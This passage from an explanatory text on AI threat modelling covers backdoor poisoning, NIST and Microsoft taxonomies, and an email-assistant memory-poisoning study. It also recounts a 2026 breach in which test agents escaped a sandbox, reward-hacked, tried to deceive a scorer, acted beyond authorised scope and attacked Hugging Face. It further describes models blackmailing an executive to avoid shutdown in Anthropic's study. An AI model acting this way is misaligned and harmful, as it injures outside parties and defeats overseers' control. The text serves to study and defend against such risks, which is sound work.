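The team then maps the system as it really operates. It records which outside text the assistant reads, which tools the assistant can use, and where a person has to approve an action. It also records what the assistant stores between sessions, since an attacker may be able to poison that memory too. Next, the team asks who might attack, what they would want and how the assistant could help them. The team ranks the possible outcomes by severity, limits what the assistant can do, and plans how to detect and respond to failures. It repeats the exercise whenever the system or the likely attacks change.

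Microsoft includes accidents in this exercise, for example when staff rely on a wrong answer, although nobody intends harm in such cases.

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's aim, what they can control and how much they know about the system. An attacker may want to disrupt a service (availability), make the system give wrong or manipulated results (integrity), or extract private information (privacy). For AI that generates text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse as a fourth aim. The attacker may control, for example, the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between.

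The table sets out threat models for two invented attackers.

| Element | Outsider who publishes web pages | Contractor who writes training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A rival of the company that uses the assistant | A worker who has taken a bribe from a fraudster |
| Aim | Make the assistant useless when it reads certain pages | Make the assistant approve payments it should refuse |
| Knowledge | Almost none (black box) | The task and the format of the examples (grey box) |
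| Access | Pages that the model's developer may collect, and pages that the assistant reads | Examples for fine-tuning, and invoices sent to the assistant |
| Vulnerability | The developer trains on text that nobody has checked | The developer trusts the contractor's work |
| Harm | Interrupted business | Stolen money |

Both attackers need access twice, once to plant the backdoor and once to deliver the trigger. In NIST's account of predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. The defender therefore has two chances to stop them. The company in the example does not train the underlying model and can't check its training data, but it can control which websites the assistant reads.

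A team cannot infer an attacker's aim from the technique alone. NIST's index for generative AI lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, but a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish disrupts a service, which is an attack on availability. A team that checked only the index entries for backdoor poisoning might overlook a rival who wants the assistant to stop working.

### The same failure without an attacker

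Models can learn bad behaviour from flawed data that nobody planted. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy because it covers only attacks, but a developer who finds a misbehaving model has to consider both poisoning and accidental flaws in the data.

Random errors usually do less damage than the same number of planted ones because random errors are not coordinated. If a faulty archive garbles a million documents and the garbled passages follow 100,000 different phrases, each phrase comes before gibberish in ten documents on average. In the experiment, even 100 documents were not enough. An attacker who puts the same phrase before gibberish in 250 documents may do more damage than the faulty archive.

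A label is the answer attached to a training example, and wrong labels work in a similar way. If hospital clerks enter 250 wrong diagnoses at random among 100,000 records, a sepsis model trained on those records may become slightly less accurate for all patients. If all 250 errors concern patients with the same rare condition, the model may be badly wrong about those patients while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

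Accidental errors can also be systematic. A fault in one publisher's software might garble the text after its copyright notice on 250 pages. The model could then learn to produce gibberish after that notice, just as if an attacker had chosen the notice as a trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test accidental contamination, but identical documents would have the same effect in training whether they were corrupted by accident or on purpose. Their result therefore suggests that developers should not rely on large amounts of clean data to offset a repeated error.

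Once the model is in use, an accidental trigger phrase takes effect only when it happens to occur, whereas an attacker who planted one can enter it deliberately and can wait until the model is doing something important.

### Why intent changes the mathematics

For accidents, the expected toll of the leaking valve in the paint factory was 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.000125 deaths a year.

Now suppose the dismissed employee uses his key. He loosens the fitting himself, waits until both workers are in the room, and brings a lighter. The chances of a leak, of ignition and of people being present all become 1, so the expected toll of an attack is

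1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 death.

An analyst who changed only the chance of a leak would get 0.05 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0125 deaths per attack. This is 80 times too low because one person's plan determines several of the factors, so they are no longer independent. Even if the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, it adds 0.001 deaths a year, eight times as many as accidents cause.

The intruder also changes which safety measures are worth paying for. The table uses the same improvements as the original calculation.

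| Measure | Fall in accidental deaths | Fall in deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Replace seals before they wear out | 50% | None |
| Remove sparks and hot surfaces | 80% | None |
| Move the work station further away | 80% | None, if he waits for somebody to come near |
| Keep less fluid in the pipe | 50% | 50% |
| Issue flame-resistant suits | 60% | 60% |
| Switch to a fluid that cannot burn | 100% | 100%, unless he brings petrol |

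Measures that make a leak, a spark or a worker's presence less likely don't help against an attacker who can arrange all three, but measures that limit the fire or protect the workers still do. A new lock, which has no effect on accidents, may prevent the attack altogether.

An attacker's freedom to choose how to attack also affects how a defender should divide a budget. Suppose a system can fail by ten routes, each of which causes one accidental failure a year. If engineers prevent 90% of the failures on one route, the total falls by 9%, from 10 to 9.1. Now suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success on any route. The same work cuts the chance on that one route to 5%, but an attacker who can use another route still has a 50% chance.

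| Defence | Accidental failures a year | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50% |
| Close 90% of one route | 9.1 | 50% |
| Close 90% of nine routes | 1.9 | 50% |
| Close 90% of all ten routes | 1 | 5% |
| Close 9% of every route | 9.1 | 45.5% |

In general, let vᵢ be the chance that route i leads to failure when something tests it. Accidents test each route with some fixed frequency wᵢ, so

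accidental failures = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

whereas the success rate of a fully informed attacker is the largest vᵢ. Closing most of one route and closing a little of every route prevent the same number of accidents, but only the second reduces the attacker's best chance.

Real attackers are rarely fully informed. An attacker who picks a route at random loses 9% from either defence, and one who knows only the improved route loses 90%. White-box analysis is still useful because it tests a defence against the worst case. A developer who carefully checks Wikipedia but accepts nine other sources unchecked has done little to stop an attacker who knows which sources are unchecked.

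### Cox's criticism of multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts of terrorism have argued about this problem for years. They often use the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. A training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, calls the formula "a widely used approach".

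In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objects that the formula ignores correlations between its three terms and that the resulting risks cannot simply be summed. He also argues that a defender cannot work out from the scores how best to spend a budget, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous.

A correlation between vulnerability and consequence can reverse a risk ranking, as an invented example shows. Assistant A is connected to both the open web and the payment system half the time. Any attack during that time succeeds and costs $100,000, and at other times no attack can do damage. Its average vulnerability is 0.5 and its average consequence is $50,000, so the formula multiplies them to give $25,000 per attack. Assistant B always has a vulnerability of 0.6 and a consequence of $60,000, which gives $36,000. The formula therefore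 ranks B as the greater risk, but attacks on A at random times would cost an average of $50,000, and an attacker who chose the time would cause a loss of $100,000.

Cox recommends working out how an attacker would respond to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the least damage:

choose d to minimise L(d, a*(d))

Here d is a defence, a*(d) is the attack that would suit the attacker best against it, and L is the resulting loss.

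In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) apply this reasoning to an attacker who can strike one of two ports. An attack would succeed 30% of the time at port A and 60% of the time at port B, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. If the attacker knows only the two percentages, he will choose B, so the defender should protect B heavily.

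Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. He attacks B in the 60% of cases where it would and turns to A in the other 40%. Heavy protection at B then leaves an expected toll of

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 deaths.

Light protection at both ports leaves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the product formula leaves out. In another of their examples, a ranking of likely attacks becomes wrong once the attacker knows it, because the attacker then avoids the options at the top.

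Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Ezell later objected that Brown and Cox's toy examples did not show that their methods would work on real problems, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider information they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

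Brown and Cox are right about the counterexample, but it proves only that the formula can go wrong, not how often a rough score would misdirect money. An organisation with hundreds of systems can't model an attacker's choices for each one and needs some way to decide which to examine first. Their better argument against ranking systems this way is that nobody had shown the formula to produce good results, even compared with random choice.

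In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a US expert committee found a solid basis for applying the formula to floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, which do not react to defences. For terrorism, it rejected the formula for calculating risk but accepted dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. It said analysts could in principle multiply the terms if they estimated each one in light of the others. The intruder's calculation at the valve meets this condition, but the result holds only for one set of defences. If the factory changes the locks, the intruder may change his plan, and the analyst has to estimate the terms again.

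The committee also described a compromise in which FEMA had halved the weight of threat in its scores for some grants, from 0.20 to 0.10, so that priorities depended less on guesses about attackers. A developer concerned about poisoning could similarly rank models mainly by the damage they could do, then study likely attacks on the few at the top.

Microsoft also advises against multiplying impact by likelihood for AI systems, but for a different reason. At a very large scale, an event that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, so a low likelihood can be misleading. This objection is weaker, because an analyst can also multiply by the number of interactions. Microsoft's advice to set priorities by impact makes more sense for attacks, because their likelihood is so hard to estimate.

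### Matching the defence to the cause

Adding clean data helps dilute random errors, but in the experiment it did little against documents that all taught the same behaviour. A developer who finds bad data therefore needs to know whether the errors are scattered, come from one faulty source, or were planted deliberately.

Data provenance records show where each document came from and who could have changed it. If gibberish always follows one publisher's copyright notice, the developer may be able to use the records to trace the problem to a fault in the publisher's software. If the cause was an attack, the developer can remove everything else from the same source and look for other sources the attacker could reach. Provenance rules can also keep out unknown contributors. They offer less protection against a trusted contractor who poisons the data, because the contractor's examples have valid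 records.

Filtering works well against random damage. If a filter catches 99% of a million garbled documents, the 10,000 that remain are scattered over many phrases and probably do little. An attacker who knew nothing about the filter would have to plant about 25,000 documents to get 250 past it. But the 99% rate applies to random damage, and an attacker who understands the filter may get most of their documents through. Souly and colleagues cite a method that can teach a model a response without including that response in the training data, so searching the data for suspicious responses would miss the attack.

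Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. In Brown and Cox's examples, the attacker has the advantage of acting after the defender, but in a poisoning attack either side can act second. A developer can apply new filters to documents that are already online, while an attacker can study a published filter before writing poisoned documents and later decides when to use the trigger. It makes sense for developers to keep some checks secret and to reinspect old data when they have better tools.

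Trigger testing means searching a finished model for inputs that set off hidden behaviour. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the right phrase, and a similar phrase may not work. In the fine-tuning experiment, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. Testing every phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 million billion three-token phrases, which would take about 250 years to test at a million a second. Researchers are developing ways to detect or draw out a backdoor without guessing the phrase, but for now, finding no backdoor through testing is weak evidence that a model has none.

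Limits on what a model may do are useful whatever causes it to fail. Microsoft recommends giving a model only the tools and access it needs, restricting it to approved sources, and requiring human approval for risky or irreversible actions. With such limits, a gibberish backdoor in the payment assistant might lose the company an afternoon's work, and a member of staff would still have to approve any false invoice that a backdoor let through. That person needs enough time and information to spot a false invoice, which somebody who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day probably doesn't have.

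## AI agents as attackers: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task by itself. Neither company has reported that any person told the agents to attack Hugging Face or wanted them to. This makes the breach harder to label than data poisoning.

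OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves success. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took part. The trouble began two months before the report was published.

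| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service crashes, and investigators find that agents had taken control of it |
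| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
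| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but they included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

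The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

### What the agents were after

Some ExploitGym tasks have no valid solution, because the specified weakness cannot be used to capture the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

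Agents given impossible tasks turned to reward hacking, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the software. But they had also read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and hoped to find clues about it in Hugging Face's private data.

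OpenAI had never turned on such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could give more than one reason.

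| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR warns that these two reasons were often hard to separate, since an agent might look for records of earlier attempts to learn how they had been scored. The accounts therefore differ less than they first appear to. METR's account is more detailed and explains why agents that already had their flags kept going.

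The counts are less reliable than they look because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classification, and METR's investigators had no time to check it carefully. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. If the model made the same mistake elsewhere, the published account makes the agents' behavior look better than it was.

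The transcripts show that agents recognised they had no permission. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and went on with the attack. A few held back. One identified the activity as malicious and declined to join. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

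### An attack on one company, a failure at the other

For Hugging Face, the breach was an attack in which an intruder exploited weaknesses in its systems to take private data. The company shut the intruder out and traced what it had done. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It would have needed to respond the same way to a criminal gang using the same methods.

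For OpenAI, the breach was a set of failures. The models were supposed to attack one piece of software through one weakness, but they attacked a company instead. In a separate summary, OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The sealed environment failed to contain the agents, and the response process, which was supposed to stop dangerous activity, allowed a run to continue on 27 June. An FMEA could list each failure in its own row, with its cause and remedy.

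There was also a hazard before anything failed on 11 July, because a persistent model skilled at breaking into computers was running without its usual safeguards. The July breach divides between the two companies much as the leaking valve did between its maker and the factory's manager, although the model, unlike the valve, searched for a way out.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) tags several weblog posts about the episode "accidental-cyberattacks". The phrase fits the facts well, since Hugging Face was attacked and the people at OpenAI did not intend it, but it leaves open how to describe the agents.

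### Does a threat need a mind that means harm?

Whether the agents were a threat in Hendrycks's sense depends on what counts as malicious or adversarial intent, and there are at least three ways to answer.

On the strictest view, intent requires a mind that means harm, so the agents were only a hazard. Much of the evidence on motive supports this conclusion. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's reconstruction told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR found many attempts to get past automated checks but only rare and weak signs of a wish to deceive people.

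However, this test is stricter than the one people apply to each other. A burglar usually wants money and may be sorry if anyone gets hurt. The hacker in Hendrycks's example wants sensitive data. Both are threats because they knowingly act against somebody else's wishes, which is presumably why his definition includes the word "adversarial". Judging by their transcripts, many of the agents also knowingly acted against somebody else's wishes.

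Transcripts cannot settle the remaining question of whether a language model can intend anything. A model trained on human writing can produce the sentence "We should continue" whether or not it has made anything like a decision, and METR's counts of motives are based on what agents wrote. More transcripts will not persuade someone who believes that intent requires consciousness.

A second view avoids the problem by counting any system that pursues a goal as a threat. The agents clearly meet this standard, since they pursued an aim for days, divided the work and appointed coordinators, one of which sent hundreds of assignments to others. But so do many harmless systems, such as chess programs and the boat in CoastRunners. The standard could be narrowed to goals that conflict with somebody's interests, but then the flattering version of ChatGPT would probably count as a threat to its users.

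The evidence on motive is also less clear than this view suggests. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective". The group's behaviour had an obvious direction, but the goal of an individual agent that sacrificed its own score is harder to identify.

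A third view is that the label should depend on whether the system adapts to defences. The agents did adapt. In early July, OpenAI closed the route they had been using to reach the internet, but about a day after the tests resumed, agents were online by another route. When Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as automated, they looked for a way around the block. But not every agent persisted. After Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, one mistook the block for a busy server and decided to wait.

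This test is the most useful one for a defender, who can apply it without a theory of mind. It identifies the cases where fixed probabilities fail, such as when someone poisons data. It is weaker as an account of intent, because bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending any harm.

It therefore makes sense for network defenders to treat such agents as a threat and count them among possible threat actors. OpenAI takes much the same position in practice. It compares the group's behaviour to coordinated attacks by "traditional threat actors", while calling the group's actions unintended. The comparison is valid even if the agents did not wish Hugging Face harm, and the evidence does not support the claim that they did.

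### Models as insider threats

A year earlier, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had tested how models behave when their goals conflict with an organisation's. The study borrowed the term "insider threat" from security, where it usually means an employee who abuses the access their employer gave them.

The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies and gave them control of an email account. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers recorded whether the model used the affair to blackmail the executive. They varied the set-up so that the model faced a threat of replacement, a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans, or both.

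In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor that shared their assigned goal. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. The emails presented a motive, a secret and a deadline together and left few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so blackmail may have looked like the obvious next step in the story. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was merely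 playing along with an obvious test, although a model's statement about what it believes is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour.

The July breach answers part of the objection, because it shows that a model can misuse its access without researchers setting a trap for it. Nobody scripted the attack on Hugging Face, and the benchmark's makers included the impossible tasks by mistake. Like Anthropic's simulated insiders, the agents started with legitimate access and used it for something they recognised as forbidden.

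The breach does not confirm the blackmail figures. No one had threatened the agents with replacement, they were not targeting a particular victim, and the models were different. The conditions were also unusual, since OpenAI had asked the agents to practise hacking and had removed the safeguards. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products. In these experiments, which it calls preliminary, the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100. If the result holds, the same model may be a much less serious insider threat in an office than in a laboratory.

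### Two meanings of "threat model"

In its lessons from the breach, OpenAI uses "threat model" in the computer-security sense, to mean an account of possible attackers. It argues that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction or move only as fast as a human team can.

Writers on AI alignment also use "threat model" to mean an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *Clarifying AI X-Risk* (DeepMind, 2022) and a companion literature review sort these accounts by their technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. In some accounts, an AI system with the wrong goals seeks power and resists control. In others, many systems interact to cause a catastrophe that none of them was pursuing. Such threat models may include a human attacker but don't require one.

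The July breach shows how a security threat model differs from an alignment threat model. A security threat model for ExploitGym would list what an agent could reach, what it might try to obtain there and which barriers stood in the way. An alignment threat model would start much earlier, in training. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for copying hidden answers or tampering with their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. It had also trained the research model to keep trying, and in rare cases models had learned to communicate through improvised channels. Impossible tasks then gave agents with these habits a reason to act on them.

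The first kind of threat model leads to stronger barriers, and the second leads to different training. Stronger barriers would have protected Hugging Face even if the agents were just as willing to attack it. Better training would also help where OpenAI does not control the barriers, such as on a customer's network. Readers must infer from context which kind of threat model a writer means. An alignment threat model in which nobody means harm describes what Hendrycks would call a hazard.

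### Response, testing and responsibility

The dispute over intent matters little in the first hours of an incident. Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had more information and reacted more slowly. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in its report that it had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The responders who investigated the alert on 27 June connected it to ExploitGym and to the agents' message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the board meant in early July.

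One explanation is that the activity did not fit the categories staff had been given. Agents cheating on a test look like a problem for researchers rather than for the security team, which handles intruders on servers. OpenAI now plans a single procedure in which certain behaviours, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, trigger a response whatever their cause. If the staff on call cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

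A later incident suggests how difficult that will be. On 20 September, according to a lawsuit described by IBTimes UK, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The lawsuit says that although OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

Tests also need to give agents a reason to stop. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They point out that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose that a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and a cheat succeeds with probability q. Admitting defeat earns 0 and cheating earns q on average, so cheating pays however small q is. If the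 test also deducts a penalty c from a cheat it catches, the average becomes

q − (1 − q) × c

and cheating stops paying once c exceeds q ÷ (1 − q). For a cheat that works one time in five, a penalty of just over 0.25 is enough. For one that works four times in five, the penalty has to exceed 4.

Knox thinks the missing penalty is probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. The July run was a test, so its scores did not train the models, and the habit of cheating must have come from earlier training. A penalty also does nothing about cheating that the scorer doesn't detect, and it could teach a model to hide its methods better. Letting agents report that a task is impossible, and giving them credit when they are right, would remove more of the motive to cheat.

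A company can be at fault for an accident, so intent alone does not settle responsibility. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said after OpenAI came forward that his company believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as The Record reports. That clears OpenAI's staff only of planning an attack. Calling the agents "threat actors" could obscure OpenAI's possible fault by making them sound like outsiders. OpenAI had trained them, removed their safeguards and restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its services.

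California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. His case concerns inadequate testing and safeguards, so the court does not have to decide what the agents meant to do. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that the higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations.

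There is still little independent evidence on fault. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of these points.

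## Microsoft's lists of AI failure modes

Shared categories might have helped OpenAI's staff recognise the danger from its agents sooner. Since 2019, Microsoft has published lists of the ways AI systems fail to give engineers, security staff and lawyers such categories. It calls every entry a failure mode, although many are attacks, weaknesses or harms by the definitions used so far.

### Intentional and unintentional failures: the 2019 list

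Microsoft made its first list of AI failure modes with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine-learning systems, and practitioners could not keep up. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts the attacks into 11 types and adds six failures that need no attacker.

Microsoft calls a failure intentional if an adversary causes it for her own ends, such as getting a wrong classification or stealing the model. A failure is unintentional if the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This second definition fits reward hacking, in which the system does earn a high score, but not "common corruption", in which the system misreads a foggy or tilted image and is therefore incorrect. The list of unintentional failures also includes "incomplete testing",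 which is an omission by the developers rather than something the system does.

The team tested a draft with Microsoft's own staff, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. Developers and lawyers kept comparing the failures to familiar software attacks such as data theft. The published list therefore records whether each attack breaks the usual rules on access, and 7 of the 11 types do not. For example, someone who sends a doctored X-ray to a diagnostic system uses the same channel as other customers. A security team that looked only for unauthorised access would miss most of these types.

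The examples come mainly from published experiments. In one, researchers added false records at a rate of 8% to the training data of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The predicted dose changed by 75% for half of the patients. Such a result shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens outside a laboratory.

Two of the examples concern stop signs. In one, an attacker trains a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carries a particular sticker. In the other, the wind has knocked the sign down. In either case a car may drive through the junction, though it might stop if it also checked a map of junctions. But an engineer can count how often signs fall down, while an attacker chooses where and when the sticker appears.

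Microsoft soon described the whole list as one of threats, although six of the entries involve no attacker. It announced the work in 2019 under the title *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats*. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guide to finding attacks on AI systems, calls the list a "Threat Taxonomy". The security expert Bruce Schneier noted that *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* covers both mistakes and attacks, and called it "a good basis for threat modeling". He is right about the 11 attacks, but not about the six entries that have no attacker to model.

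According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the list led Microsoft to give all its machine-learning engineers a threat model to work through before release, and its security responders a standard way to classify weaknesses. In 2020 Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations published a separate catalogue of the security failures. This catalogue later became MITRE ATLAS.

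### Safety and security failures: the 2025 taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, wrote the next list, which covers AI agents, and released it in April 2025. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues say they interviewed outside developers, consulted staff across Microsoft, reviewed code and threat models, and tried to make agents fail in tests. They also considered kinds of agent that nobody had built yet. They call the exercise a failure mode and effects analysis and trace most failures to their effects, but they don't score severity or likelihood.

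Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy no longer divides failures by intent. Security failures compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society. The taxonomy also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing failures, which occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
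|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 entries, such as organisational knowledge loss | 6 entries, such as agent injection (adding a malicious agent to a group) |
| Existing | 7 entries, such as hallucinations | 10 entries, such as memory poisoning |

Some failure modes are in a surprising column. Under "excessive agency", a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss him. The taxonomy lists this as a security failure, although no attacker is involved and the victim is a person. In another scenario, an agent that is running out of database space deletes all the existing records to make room for new ones. That sounds like a loss of integrity and availability, but the taxonomy lists it under safety. The two scenarios are classified differently even though, in both, an agent with too much power does something nobody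 asked for.

### Sorting the entries again

The table relabels eight entries from the 2025 taxonomy.

| Entry | Example | More exact label |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | An agent gives a melting point that is too high, and the heat damages laboratory equipment | Failure mode |
| Loss of data provenance | Agents drop a document's "classified" marking when they pass it on | Failure mode |
| Incorrect permissions | An agent can read personnel data that its users may not see | Vulnerability |
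| Insufficient isolation | Code written by an agent can reach a company's database | Vulnerability |
| Memory poisoning | An attacker gets an instruction into an agent's memory | Attack |
| Resource exhaustion | An attacker makes a system call one agent 100,000 times | Attack |
| Parasocial relationships | A vulnerable user becomes romantically attached to an agent | Hazard |
| Organisational knowledge loss | A company no longer knows how to keep its own accounts | Effect |

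A user's romantic attachment to an agent counts as a hazard rather than a failure because the agent may be working as its designers intended. In the taxonomy's scenario, the user suffers when a technical change resets the agent's personality.

Bryan and colleagues list knowledge loss both as a failure mode and as an effect of that failure mode. In their scenario, an agent keeps a company's accounts until the agent's supplier goes out of business. The company's loss of bookkeeping skill is an effect of relying on the agent. It is also a vulnerability, because the supplier's collapse would do little damage if the company could still keep its own accounts.

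More exact labels help people decide what to do. An engineer can repair the part of an agent that drops markings, and can withdraw an unnecessary permission before anyone misuses it. Nobody can repair "knowledge loss" directly, so a manager has to trace it to a cause, such as the decision to stop training accountants.

### The poisoned email assistant

The 2025 taxonomy includes a case study of memory poisoning, an attack on what an agent stores during use rather than on its training data. The researchers built an email assistant on GPT-4o that could answer an email, ignore it or notify its user. It could also choose what to save to memory. They first sent it one email containing a hidden instruction to forward messages about the company's internal code to an outsider. Then they sent 30 ordinary emails, 10 for each type of response. The 10 that called for an answer were all about internal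 code.

The attack succeeded in 4 of those 10 cases. In the other six, the assistant had not looked at its memory before answering. The researchers then told the assistant to check its memory before every reply, and the success rate rose to more than 80%. The probabilities multiply:

P(leak) = P(assistant reads its memory) × P(it obeys the instruction, given that it reads it)

In the first round this was 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In the second round, the assistant always read its memory and obeyed more than 80% of the time.

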